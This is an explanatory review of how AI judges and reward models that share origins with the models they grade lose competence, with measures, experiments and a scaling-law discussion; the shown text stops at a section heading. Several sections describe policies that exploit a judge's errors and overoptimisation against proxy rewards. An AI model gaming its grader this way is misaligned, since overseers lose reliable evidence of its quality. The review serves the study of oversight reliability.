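# Loss of competence in AI judges that come from the same training process as the models they grade

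## What does it mean for an AI judge to lose competence?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of another language model. Developers use judges to supply rewards during training, to score finished models, and to audit work that no person has time to read. The model being trained is usually called the policy. The judge and the policy often share weights, training data, a training procedure, or a base model, which is the network produced by the first, general phase of training on text. Using such a judge is cheap and convenient, and a developer at the frontier may have no better one available. But the policy changes with every step of training, and in some set-ups the judge changes too, so a judge that graded well at the start may not grade well at the end.

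Competence here means how well a judge separates good outputs from bad ones in a specified set. The set has to be specified because the same judge can do well on one model's answers and barely better than guessing on another's.

### How a judge's verdicts train a policy

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers. The judge reads each answer, usually alongside a written criterion, and returns a verdict. Software converts the verdict into a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high rewards become more likely. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version for tasks without an answer key, such as medical consultation. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, and an answer earns that weight if the judge outputs "True" rather than "False" for the criterion. The algorithm then compares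 each answer's reward with the average for all answers to the same prompt.

Nothing in this loop checks the judge's verdicts. A wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so training makes both more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and the reward model scores the policy. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of this human work. They had a model critique and revise its own harmful answers under 16 written principles, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The resulting policy wrote pairs of answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and a "feedback model" picked the less harmful answer in each pair. They trained the reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons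 and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The feedback model was typically a pretrained model from Anthropic's own series, so the judge and the policy shared an origin from the method's first use.

Bai and colleagues wanted to use fewer human labels and shorten the time between experiments. They also wanted a way to oversee systems that match or outperform people, but said this would work only if the supervisor's capability grew in proportion to that of the model it supervises and the supervisor stayed aligned with its overseers' goals. They noticed that too much training against the AI-derived reward produced odd behaviour, such as stock phrases of reassurance in most answers to hostile prompts.

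Cost was another major reason for the move to AI judges. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put an AI preference label at about $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives a wider gap, with less than a cent for an AI preference and $1 to $10 or more for a human one, and writes that AI feedback eventually became the default. Leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that many systems keep some human supervision because bias or a change in the judge's inputs can distort the training objective. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Bias is probably worse for training, because random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, whereas a consistent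 error rewards the same wrong behaviour every time.

### Four degrees of common origin

Judges differ in how closely they are related to the policy. Four arrangements cover most of the experiments, from the closest relation to the most distant:

- The same weights. One model both answers and grades. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair, and the updated model repeated the process. A frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy trains, which is why they let the judge change, and by their measurements its judging got better over three rounds.
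- A frozen earlier copy. Zhang and colleagues fixed the judge to the policy's initial weights. The feedback then stays stable, and any improvement cannot come from a stronger teacher. The design relies on the observation that language models are often better at telling good answers from bad than at writing good ones.
- A sibling from the same base model. Judge and policy start from one pretrained network and go through different later training.
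- A model from another developer, with separate weights and a separate training run.

Even the last arrangement does not guarantee independence, because developers train models on other models' outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three relations between a judge and the model that generated a policy's training data. The two may be the same model, one may inherit from the other (through fine-tuning or training on its outputs), or both may belong to one family. The team trained small Mistral and Qwen models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three large models as judges. In four of six comparisons, the judges clearly favoured the model trained on their own answers, with bias scores between 16% and 28%. In the other two, both between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were close to zero. So training data alone can bias a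 judge, though it does not always do so, and outsiders can seldom rule out such a relation because most developers do not disclose their training data. However, the judges chose between two answers without an answer key, which can reveal favouritism but does not test whether they notice errors.

### Measuring a judge on 1,000 answers

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The judge accepts 665 of the 700 correct answers and 30 of the 300 wrong ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, is 95%. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 10%. Discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.85. A value of 1 means the judge accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. A value of 0 means it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about which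 answers are correct.

Statisticians call discrimination Youden's J. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing judges by discrimination, or a rescaled version of it, because unlike ordinary accuracy, it does not depend on the share of correct answers in the test set. A judge that accepts everything would be 70% accurate on these 1,000 answers but have a discrimination of zero.

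The judge accepts 695 answers, or 69.5%. The judge–truth gap, the share of answers it accepts minus the share that are correct, is only −0.5 percentage points. The gap is this small partly by luck, because the 35 correct answers that the judge rejects nearly cancel the 30 wrong ones that it accepts.

Suppose that some weeks later the judge still accepts 95% of correct answers but also accepts 60% of wrong ones. The policy still gets 700 right. The judge now passes 665 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 84.5%. The gap has grown to +14.5 points and discrimination has fallen to 0.35. The share of wrong answers among those the judge accepts has risen from 4% to 21%. Because the pass rate has risen by 15 points, anyone who watches only that number would think the policy had improved.

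The remaining measure, AUC, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC requires graded scores, such as marks out of ten or a stated confidence, and summarises performance over every possible cut-off for acceptance. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The accept-or-reject verdicts in the example are not enough to calculate it. If we assume that the judge's scores for correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.84.

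### Three ways to lose competence

The rise in false positives from 10% to 60% could have come about in quite different ways.

The judge's own skill may have fallen, so that it would now grade the same answers worse than before. This requires a change in the judge, most obviously in its weights, and later training can change how well a model judges. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. The post-trained versions were on average worse at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, several base models did poorly and post-training corrected their answers. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well even where the models' answers did not,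 which suggests that the models had the information but did not use it in their answers. None of these models was grading a policy in a training loop, so the result shows only that post-training can raise or lower judging skill, depending on the task.

Alternatively, the judge may be unchanged and the policy may have moved to outputs that the judge handles badly. The judge would still score 0.85 on the old answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that on biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a discrimination of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.53 and 0.18 on the same two sets. Belonging to the same family as Gemma 3 does not alone explain its lower score, because Mistral Large had the same trouble with the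 same answers. The differences were much smaller on mathematics questions. Fiedler compared two finished models rather than one model at two points in its training, so this is evidence that an unchanged judge can fail on different outputs, but not yet that training drives a policy towards such outputs.

The remaining possibility is that the judge and the policy shared blind spots from the start, meaning kinds of error that the judge consistently misses. In that case the judge loses nothing, because it never had the competence. A developer who looks for a decline will find none, and the judge may look excellent on test items that contain other kinds of error. This case can also overlap with the others. If training rewards errors that the judge misses, the policy may produce more of them, and the judge will then be worse at telling good current outputs from bad ones, even though its blind spots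 have not changed.

Distinguishing these cases matters in practice because they call for different responses. A developer can restore an earlier version of a judge that has deteriorated, but this doesn't help if the judge never changed. Replacing a judge with a closely related model may not help either if both have the same blind spot.

### Why a single score cannot tell them apart

Collot and colleagues write down the relation between the pass rate and true quality. If q is the share of answers that are correct, then

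pass rate = true-positive rate × q + false-positive rate × (1 − q).

The observed pass rate depends on three unknown numbers, which are the policy's true accuracy, how often the judge accepts correct answers, and how often it accepts wrong ones. In the example, the pass rate of 84.5% came from a worse judge and an unchanged policy, but the original judge would also produce 84.5% if the policy had improved and now got about 88% of its answers right. The pass rate can also stay the same while the policy gets worse. If it were still 69.5%, as on the first day, but came from the worse judge, only about 27% of the answers would be correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes the extreme case, in which a judge that accepts everything reports a perfect score whatever the true accuracy.

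If the judge's two error rates are known, the pass rate can be corrected by solving the equation for q. The correction is only as accurate as those rates. A developer who measured them at the start and applied them to the later pass rate of 84.5% would conclude that the policy had reached 88%, when it was still at 70%. Fiedler found this type of error in real data, where reusing error rates measured on one model's answers for another's produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

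Falling scores are just as ambiguous, because the policy may have got worse or the judge may have started to reject correct answers. Telling the explanations apart requires answers with trusted labels, including old answers for the judge to grade again and new answers from the current policy.

### A shifted threshold

If an AI judge scores every answer and accepts those above a cut-off, its verdicts can change because the scores no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones, or merely because the cut-off has moved. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, calls the first a change in sensitivity and the second a change in criterion. As *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains for human observers, a more lenient criterion raises both correct and false acceptances, and a stricter one lowers both.

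The worse judge in the example accepts far more wrong answers but no more correct ones, so it does not fit that pattern. The table compares it with a judge that has only become lenient, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| | Original judge | Judge with lower sensitivity | Judge with a lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 700 | 665 | 665 | 699 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 300 | 30 | 180 | 180 |
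| Pass rate | 69.5% | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| Discrimination | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Discrimination falls about equally far for the lenient judge and for the judge that has become worse at ranking answers, because it measures only the verdicts at one cut-off. AUC falls only for the second judge. A developer with access to the scores can correct the lenient judge by moving the cut-off, but no cut-off restores the second judge's original performance, because its scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

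Thresholds do move in practice, sometimes for trivial reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 19 small auditing tasks, in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or violated one. They varied how elaborately the assistant described its own checking. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail. But as the description grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, even though its weights, the recommendations and the evidence had not changed. Two of the five models hardly reacted. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion, which seems right, but error detection was so close to 100% that it is hard to tell whether sensitivity changed as well.

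How much a shift matters depends on how the verdicts are used. In an audit, an overseer that rejects 96% of sound work is of little use, even if it could rank that work well. In a training loop that compares each answer with the average of its group, adding the same amount to every graded score has no effect. But if the judge only accepts or rejects answers, a lenient judge may pass the whole group. Every answer then earns the same reward, and the policy gets no signal from that prompt.

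## Does a judge get worse when it is trained together with the model it grades?

Training a judge together with the policy can improve it for a few rounds, though human labels explain much of the measured improvement. In one four-round experiment, a self-judging model's agreement with people rose, then fell back to about where it started. Over weeks or months, a small model that learns from its own verdicts can lose everything it gained at its task. But the experiment that ran this long measured the model's performance on the task, not its grading of a fixed set of answers, so it is unclear how much judging skill the model lost.

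A judge is co-trained if the developer updates it during the same run as the policy, whether or not the two share weights. In the simplest case, one model is both judge and policy.

### How a model trains on its own verdicts

Human judgement had already shaped the judge in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop before it produced any rewards. The team first fine-tuned a pretrained model on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers. One set contained 3,200 human-written answers to imitate. The other contained 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A model wrote these gradings, but the team kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

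In the training loop, a separate, fixed model writes the prompts, and the model being trained answers each one four times. The same model then acts as the judge and grades each answer three times, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Software averages the three scores and drops any prompt whose answers all have the same average. For the remaining prompts, an algorithm called direct preference optimisation changes the model's weights to make the best answer more likely relative to the worst. Because the model and the judge share these weights, the update also changes the judge.

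These steps don't use human rankings. The loop also doesn't generate new examples of grading, because its preference pairs consist of answers rather than verdicts. Any change in judging is a side effect of training the same weights to produce answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at following the instruction to grade. Grading could also get worse, if training on answers overwrites something it relies on.

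### Accuracy from round to round

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on human-ranked answers that they had kept out of training. Without the human-checked grading examples, the model ranked 65.1% of answer pairs the same way people did. With them it reached 78.7%, and two rounds of the self-rewarding loop raised this to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The examples therefore added 13.6 percentage points, and self-rewarding added 3. Switching to a differently worded five-point grading prompt had a larger effect, lowering agreement from 65.1% to 26.6% for the model without grading examples.

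The test answers stayed the same, while the average length of the policy's own answers more than doubled over the two rounds. AI judges often favour long answers, so the judge may have been rewarding length, and a test on a fixed set of human answers might not reveal this. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one setting and don't know whether the policy could exploit the judge in their set-up.

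Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that if a loop trains a model to answer but not to judge, and its judging fails to keep up, the model may stop improving or learn to exploit the judge's errors. They had Llama 3 8B act as a "meta-judge" in addition to answering and judging. The meta-judge compares two verdicts on the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

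In Wu and colleagues' version, the model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer 11 times. The software picks the answer whose 11 scores vary most, and the meta-judge compares the verdicts on it two at a time, in both orders. A rating system like the one used for chess players then ranks the verdicts. The best and worst form a preference pair, which trains the model to judge just as pairs of answers train it to respond. Wu and colleagues trained on both kinds of pair for two rounds, and on answer pairs alone for another two.

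The table shows how often each judge ranked the two answers in a pair the same way people had. The Llama 2 results aren't directly comparable with the others, but the two Llama 3 runs started from the same model and used the same test.

| | Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | Llama 3 8B, self-rewarding | Llama 3 8B, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grading examples | 65.1% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
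| After grading examples | 78.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 80.4% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 81.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | not run | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | not run | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The judge with the meta-judge lost more than five points in the first round, gained almost nine in the second, and lost nearly four over the last two, finishing where Llama 3 8B had been before this training. The ordinary self-rewarding judge finished slightly below its starting point. Wu and colleagues trained only on answers in the last two rounds, so the late decline would fit with the idea that learning to answer can weaken judging when both rely on the same weights. However, the test had only 190 prompts, so a change of three or four points may partly be noise.

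Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the policy's answers had moved away from the human answers in the test. A judge adapted to machine-written answers might do worse on human ones without getting worse at grading the policy's answers. To test judging on machine-written text, they compared the judges' preferences with GPT-4's on answers from the original Llama 3 8B. When each judge picked its best and worst of seven answers, the meta-judge version matched GPT-4's preferences 60.1% of the time after the first round and 64.5% after the fourth. But the ordinary self-rewarding judge reached 64.4%, so training on verdicts made almost no difference by the end. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had chosen, the final meta-judge version scored 57.4%, against 56.0% for the original model. None of these tests used answers from the current policy, which the judge graded during training.

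The clearest damage was score inflation. After one round, the meta-judge picked the verdict with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%, and training on its choices led the judge to give higher scores. When Wu and colleagues had successive versions of the judge grade answers from the original model, the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. The answers were no better, so the judge had become more lenient. It may have kept some of its ability to tell answers apart, because it began to give scores such as 4.75 despite instructions to use whole numbers, but Wu and colleagues concluded that the inflation reduced this ability.

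Meanwhile the policy kept improving. Its win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. A policy can benefit from a co-trained judge that ends up agreeing with people no more than it did at the start, so a better policy is not good evidence of a better judge.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why repeated self-rewarding can succeed. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) they assume a different reward from the one in these experiments. Their judge has no rubric and gives no marks. Instead, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the logarithm of the probability that the current model π would write it:

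r(y | x) = log π(y | x).

An answer the model is likely to give therefore also gets a high reward. Each round maximises this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the current model.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a prompt 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If the reward and the penalty have equal weight, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The order of the two answers never changes, so in this idealised case the judge gets neither better nor worse at telling right from wrong, and the model only becomes more certain of the answer it favoured at the start.

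The theorem is about this growing certainty. It bounds the chance that, on a random prompt, the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n examples each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that the starting model gives to its most likely answer, so it is large when these probabilities are low. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely answer on any prompt. γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

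Fu and colleagues emphasise the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with each round. They conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model, where "poor" means unsure rather than inaccurate. The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because their definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and by this formula extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

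The theorem's guarantee doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that has become certain of a wrong answer still satisfies it. The theorem may help explain why self-rewarding makes models more consistent, but it doesn't show that a judge stays competent. It also doesn't show what happens when the reward comes from a written verdict, whose errors may not match the model's preferences when it answers.

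### A year of self-judging

Four rounds of training are few for a model meant to keep learning while people use it. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a related loop for up to a year with Qwen3 0.6B, a very small language model. The model shopped for a simulated user in WebShop, a test environment that imitates an online store. Each day it attempted 30 requests, a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight the model trained on those. This training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original network. The model also took regular exams on 50 requests it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched the requests.

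Kongsilp compared several judges. One used the true outcome and accepted every attempt that earned at least half of WebShop's full score. Another was the model itself, which read its own steps and the resulting purchase and answered "good" or "bad". In a third set of runs, the model was not trained.

At first, self-judging worked almost as well as using the true outcome. From a starting score of about 13, the self-judging runs reached an average of 55 by day 7, compared with 62 for the true-outcome runs. By day 14, the true-outcome runs were at 63.2, while the self-judging runs had fallen to 27.0, and every self-judging run scored lower than it had a week earlier. Only four self-judging runs finished, and their score was not reliably different from the untrained models' 14.2 (p = 0.12).

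Letting the model read the user's reaction before judging itself did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp followed five such runs for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five runs at zero. A single true-outcome run stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning. Each design averaged between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 a week later.

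These are task scores, which can fall for reasons other than a worse judge. The closest thing to a measure of the judge is the share of failed attempts among those it accepted, which ranged from 17% to 47% across the two-week self-judging runs. Kongsilp reports this share for each whole run, not for each day. Even a daily figure would be hard to interpret, because it also depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. If the model succeeds at 60% of its tasks, 14% of the accepted attempts are failures. If its success rate drops to 20%, half of the accepted attempts are failures, even though the judge hasn't changed.

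Across 97 two-week runs with all kinds of judge, runs with more accepted failures among their lessons ended with lower exam scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp similarly notes that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost nothing except failures. Among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures only weakly separated the runs that ended well from those that ended badly. To measure a loss of judging skill directly, the day-14 model would have to regrade the attempts from the first days.

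The comparison is also limited because the self-judging model got a second try after a rejected attempt and could learn from the difference between the two, while the true-outcome runs had no second tries. Part of the gap may come from this extra training. The skill was also simple. Before training, the model completed a purchase on only 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of training with the true outcome, it did so on 99%, but how well its purchases matched the requests hardly changed. The runs that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. A larger model with a subtler task might behave differently.

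### Why a frozen judge did not solve the problem

If a changing judge caused the decline, a frozen one should prevent it. Kongsilp built a separate reader, another copy of Qwen3 0.6B with its own adapter, and kept it fixed throughout each run. It received the user's request and reaction, but never the model's work or its result. The outside signal therefore came from the user, who in WebShop knew whether the purchase was right.

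The first version of the reader barely changed in accuracy on 302 recorded reactions, scoring 82.6% on day 0 and 82.8% on day 14. Runs that used it averaged 39.7 on the exam, compared with 16.1 for runs in which models judged themselves and could see the user's reaction. With five runs each, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The users in that experiment reacted in plain, fixed sentences. When Kongsilp switched to users who behaved more like people, a second version of the reader mistook politeness for approval. In one case the model bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt full marks. Three of five runs trained on such attempts on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day, and never recovered. The reader's weights were frozen, so it had this flaw from the start and had not deteriorated. A few mistakes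 were enough to cause the drop because each run had so few lessons on its first night.

The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it accepted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Kongsilp had designed it with this failure in mind, so the test was not fully independent. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome runs' score of 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

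The four good runs then got worse too, scoring 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, when the true-outcome runs still averaged 61.8. Only 2% to 10% of the attempts these four runs learned from over the 60 days were failures, so the decline is hard to explain by a deteriorating judge or a large number of wrong lessons.

A shortage of lessons might explain why the gains faded with the third reader. It accepted only 10% to 13% of the successful attempts, so the model got about two lessons a day instead of the roughly 20 it got from the true outcome. Yet most runs with the first reader had held their gains for two weeks on seven lessons or fewer. Kongsilp doesn't settle on a cause and proposes giving a true-outcome run only two lessons a day to see whether its gains also fade.

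A second task gives further reason to think the policy can decline even when the judge does not. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job, Kongsilp trained Qwen3 1.7B for 30 days on conversations that had truly succeeded. The judge made no errors, but the model's overall success rate still fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the training conversations were about airlines. The model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. There were only three runs and the tests were small, but the fall in telecom is large. Correct verdicts apparently did not protect the model from the effects of unbalanced training data.

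The same model fell to 4% with the frozen reader as judge. The customers could not see the database and often thanked the model for work it had not done. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. An outside signal can correct a judge only about things that the people giving the signal can check.

### Answering and grading in the same weights

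Another way to look for harm from joint training is to measure how far the shared weights move when a model learns several tasks at once. Batjargal and Tomuro tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026). They adapted SPARK, a method that reuses a model's answers and the results of checking them to teach the same model to evaluate and correct its work.

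In one condition, the model wrote programs and learned only from whether they passed their tests. In the other, the same adapter also learned to choose the better of two programs and to repair failing ones. Batjargal and Tomuro measured drift with KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives the same output probabilities as the original and grows as those probabilities differ more. After five rounds, it was 0.0024 for the model that only wrote programs and 0.0822, about 34 times as much, for the model that also learned to choose and repair them.

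The second model improved on its training problems but got slightly worse on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems. It solved 77.1% of them on the first attempt, whereas the other model matched the original's 79.6%. The average length of its answers during training also fell, from 185 tokens (pieces of words or code) to 95. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the comparison task, where an answer is a single letter, made the shared adapter favour short responses.

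Each condition was run only once, and a difference of two or three points on HumanEval amounts to only a few problems. The drift is too large to dismiss in the same way, but the second model also received more training steps, so the extra tasks may not account for all of it.

The study measured code generation, not judging skill. KL divergence measures how much the model's outputs changed, not whether its verdicts got better or worse. The extra training also involved little grading. Repair had 20 times the weight of comparison, and Batjargal and Tomuro turned off the task of marking a single program as correct or incorrect because they expected its one-word answers to interfere with writing code. The experiment supports the claim that training shared weights on extra tasks can disturb the policy. That is a reason to consider a separate adapter for the judge, which Batjargal and Tomuro recommend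 trying, but the experiment provides no evidence that this would preserve judging skill.

### Separate judges and outside labels

SPARK has a safeguard that ordinary self-rewarding lacks. In Batjargal and Tomuro's version, the comparison task pairs a program that passed its tests with one that failed, so the label comes from the tests and not from the model's own opinion. The judge can still learn to make errors if the tests are incomplete, but it can't confirm its own mistakes by repeating them.

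Many tasks have no tests to run. For these, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to get labels from how answers are produced. Their system, *J-Zero*, has a "Challenger" that writes difficult tasks, a "Solver" that answers them, and a judge with its own weights. The judge scores the Solver's answers, and those scores are used to train the Challenger and the Solver. The judge then trains on pairs of answers to new tasks.

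The judge is trained on two types of answer pairs. In the first, the Solver and the Challenger both answer the same task, and the label always marks the Solver's answer as better, because training has rewarded the Solver for good answers and the Challenger only for hard questions. In the second, the Challenger splits a task into smaller parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The label marks this combined answer as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task. Training raises the judge's score for the answer marked as better relative to the other.

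Neither label depends on the judge's existing scores, so the judge is not simply learning to agree with itself. But the labels are assumptions about which answer tends to be better, and some will be wrong. They could also teach the judge a shortcut, such as rewarding length if combined answers are usually longer.

Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge limits how much the Solver can improve, because further training stops helping once the judge can't distinguish between the Solver's answers. Their results are consistent with this. Policies trained with the co-trained judge performed better overall than policies trained with a frozen one. They also kept improving for at least ten rounds, while earlier methods declined after two. On average, J-Zero beat these earlier methods by 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 8.0 points on tasks without them.

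These benchmark scores measure the policy, so they are weaker evidence about the judge than a direct test on labelled answers from each round would be. The judge also came from a different model family than the policy. In the main experiments the Challenger and Solver were Qwen3 models, while the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle therefore describes only the loop, since the judge had already been trained before it. Chu and colleagues provide evidence that a capable separate judge can usefully keep learning, but they don't show that a model can teach itself to judge from nothing.

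Zhou, Luo and colleagues rely on people instead. In *VeriFine* (2026) they trained models to reason about driving and robot navigation, using a vision-language model as the judge. The judge is shown the scene and grades the policy's reasoning against a rubric, without a reference answer. The rubric covers, among other things, whether the proposed action is safe and whether the reasoning accurately describes the scene. A large model applies the full rubric, and a smaller one is trained to imitate its grades so that grading takes little enough compute to use in training.

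The system collects outputs from the newly updated policy, particularly those on which the judge is uncertain or inconsistent. Human experts mark them, and an AI agent revises the rubric until the judge's agreement with the experts stops improving. The experts then review the remaining disagreements and can correct the judge, clarify the rubric or change their own earlier marks. This review is the important difference from the self-rewarding loop. Cases from previous rounds stay in the collection so that a revision that fixes a new error doesn't bring back an old one.

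Zhou and colleagues then trained driving policies with successive versions of the judge, each time from the same initial weights and with the same training budget, so later policies had no head start. A separate judge scored the policies' reasoning against human-written references. The untrained policy scored 60.6, the policy trained with the first version of the judge scored 67.3, and the policy trained with the third version scored 71.6. The judges also selected the training examples, so the improvement reflects better selection as well as better rewards.

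Without references, the scores rose further, from 68.1 to 77.5 and then 83.1. The policies had trained against this kind of judge, so part of the additional gain may come from reasoning that suits the judge rather than from better reasoning. Zhou and colleagues treat such a divergence as a warning sign. The system requests human help when the judge's rewards and the reference-based scores no longer move together, even if the judge has not changed since the last round.

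## Can an unchanged judge lose its ability to assess a model that is still learning?

A frozen judge can lose its ability to assess the answers the policy is currently producing, even though it grades old answers as well at the end of training as it did at the start. As the policy's answers changed, several frozen judges went from accepting around half of the wrong answers to accepting nine in ten or more. The decline was worst where the policy made many mistakes and the judge was weak to begin with. Other frozen judges continued to grade well, at least over a few hundred steps of training.

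### How training finds a judge's errors

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question, two correct and six wrong. The judge accepts both correct answers and three of the wrong ones, which look like good solutions, and rejects the other three. Training makes the five accepted answers more likely and the three rejected ones less likely. If this continues until the rejected kind disappears, and the rest keep their proportions, 40% of the policy's answers will be correct, up from 25%. But the judge now accepts everything the policy writes. Its false-positive rate has risen from 50% to 100% and its discrimination has fallen from 0.5 to zero, although it would still reject the three answers it rejected before.

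The policy improves in this example because the judge can recognise some of its mistakes. Once those mistakes are gone, correct answers no longer earn more reward than wrong ones. If convincing wrong answers are easier to produce than correct ones, further training may make the policy worse.

Researchers first measured this effect carefully in reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimised policies against each frozen proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell.

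Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, which gives

R = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, the curve is

R = d(α − β log d).

Quality improves faster at the start when α is larger, and begins to fall sooner when β is larger. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The best-of-n formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Overoptimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons.

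Part of the problem is statistical. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent random error, selecting high-scoring answers also favours answers whose errors raised their scores. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in quality. This explains why high scores overstate quality. But quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the fall in quality.

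*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes an unchanged judge's loss of accuracy to a change in the answers it grades. A reward model learns from answers by the starting policy. If it can't represent human preferences exactly, training gives it the best approximation for those answers. As the policy learns, its answers change, and a different approximation would fit them better. Even unlimited preference data on the old answers would not fix this.

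*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Some experiments with AI judges don't reach that stage, because accuracy stays flat while the judge accepts more answers.

Selection can produce this pattern without changing either model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them without seeing the tests. The judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate for a single program per problem, and 59 points higher for the program it rated highest out of 16. The true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

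### Why the gap depends on the policy's accuracy

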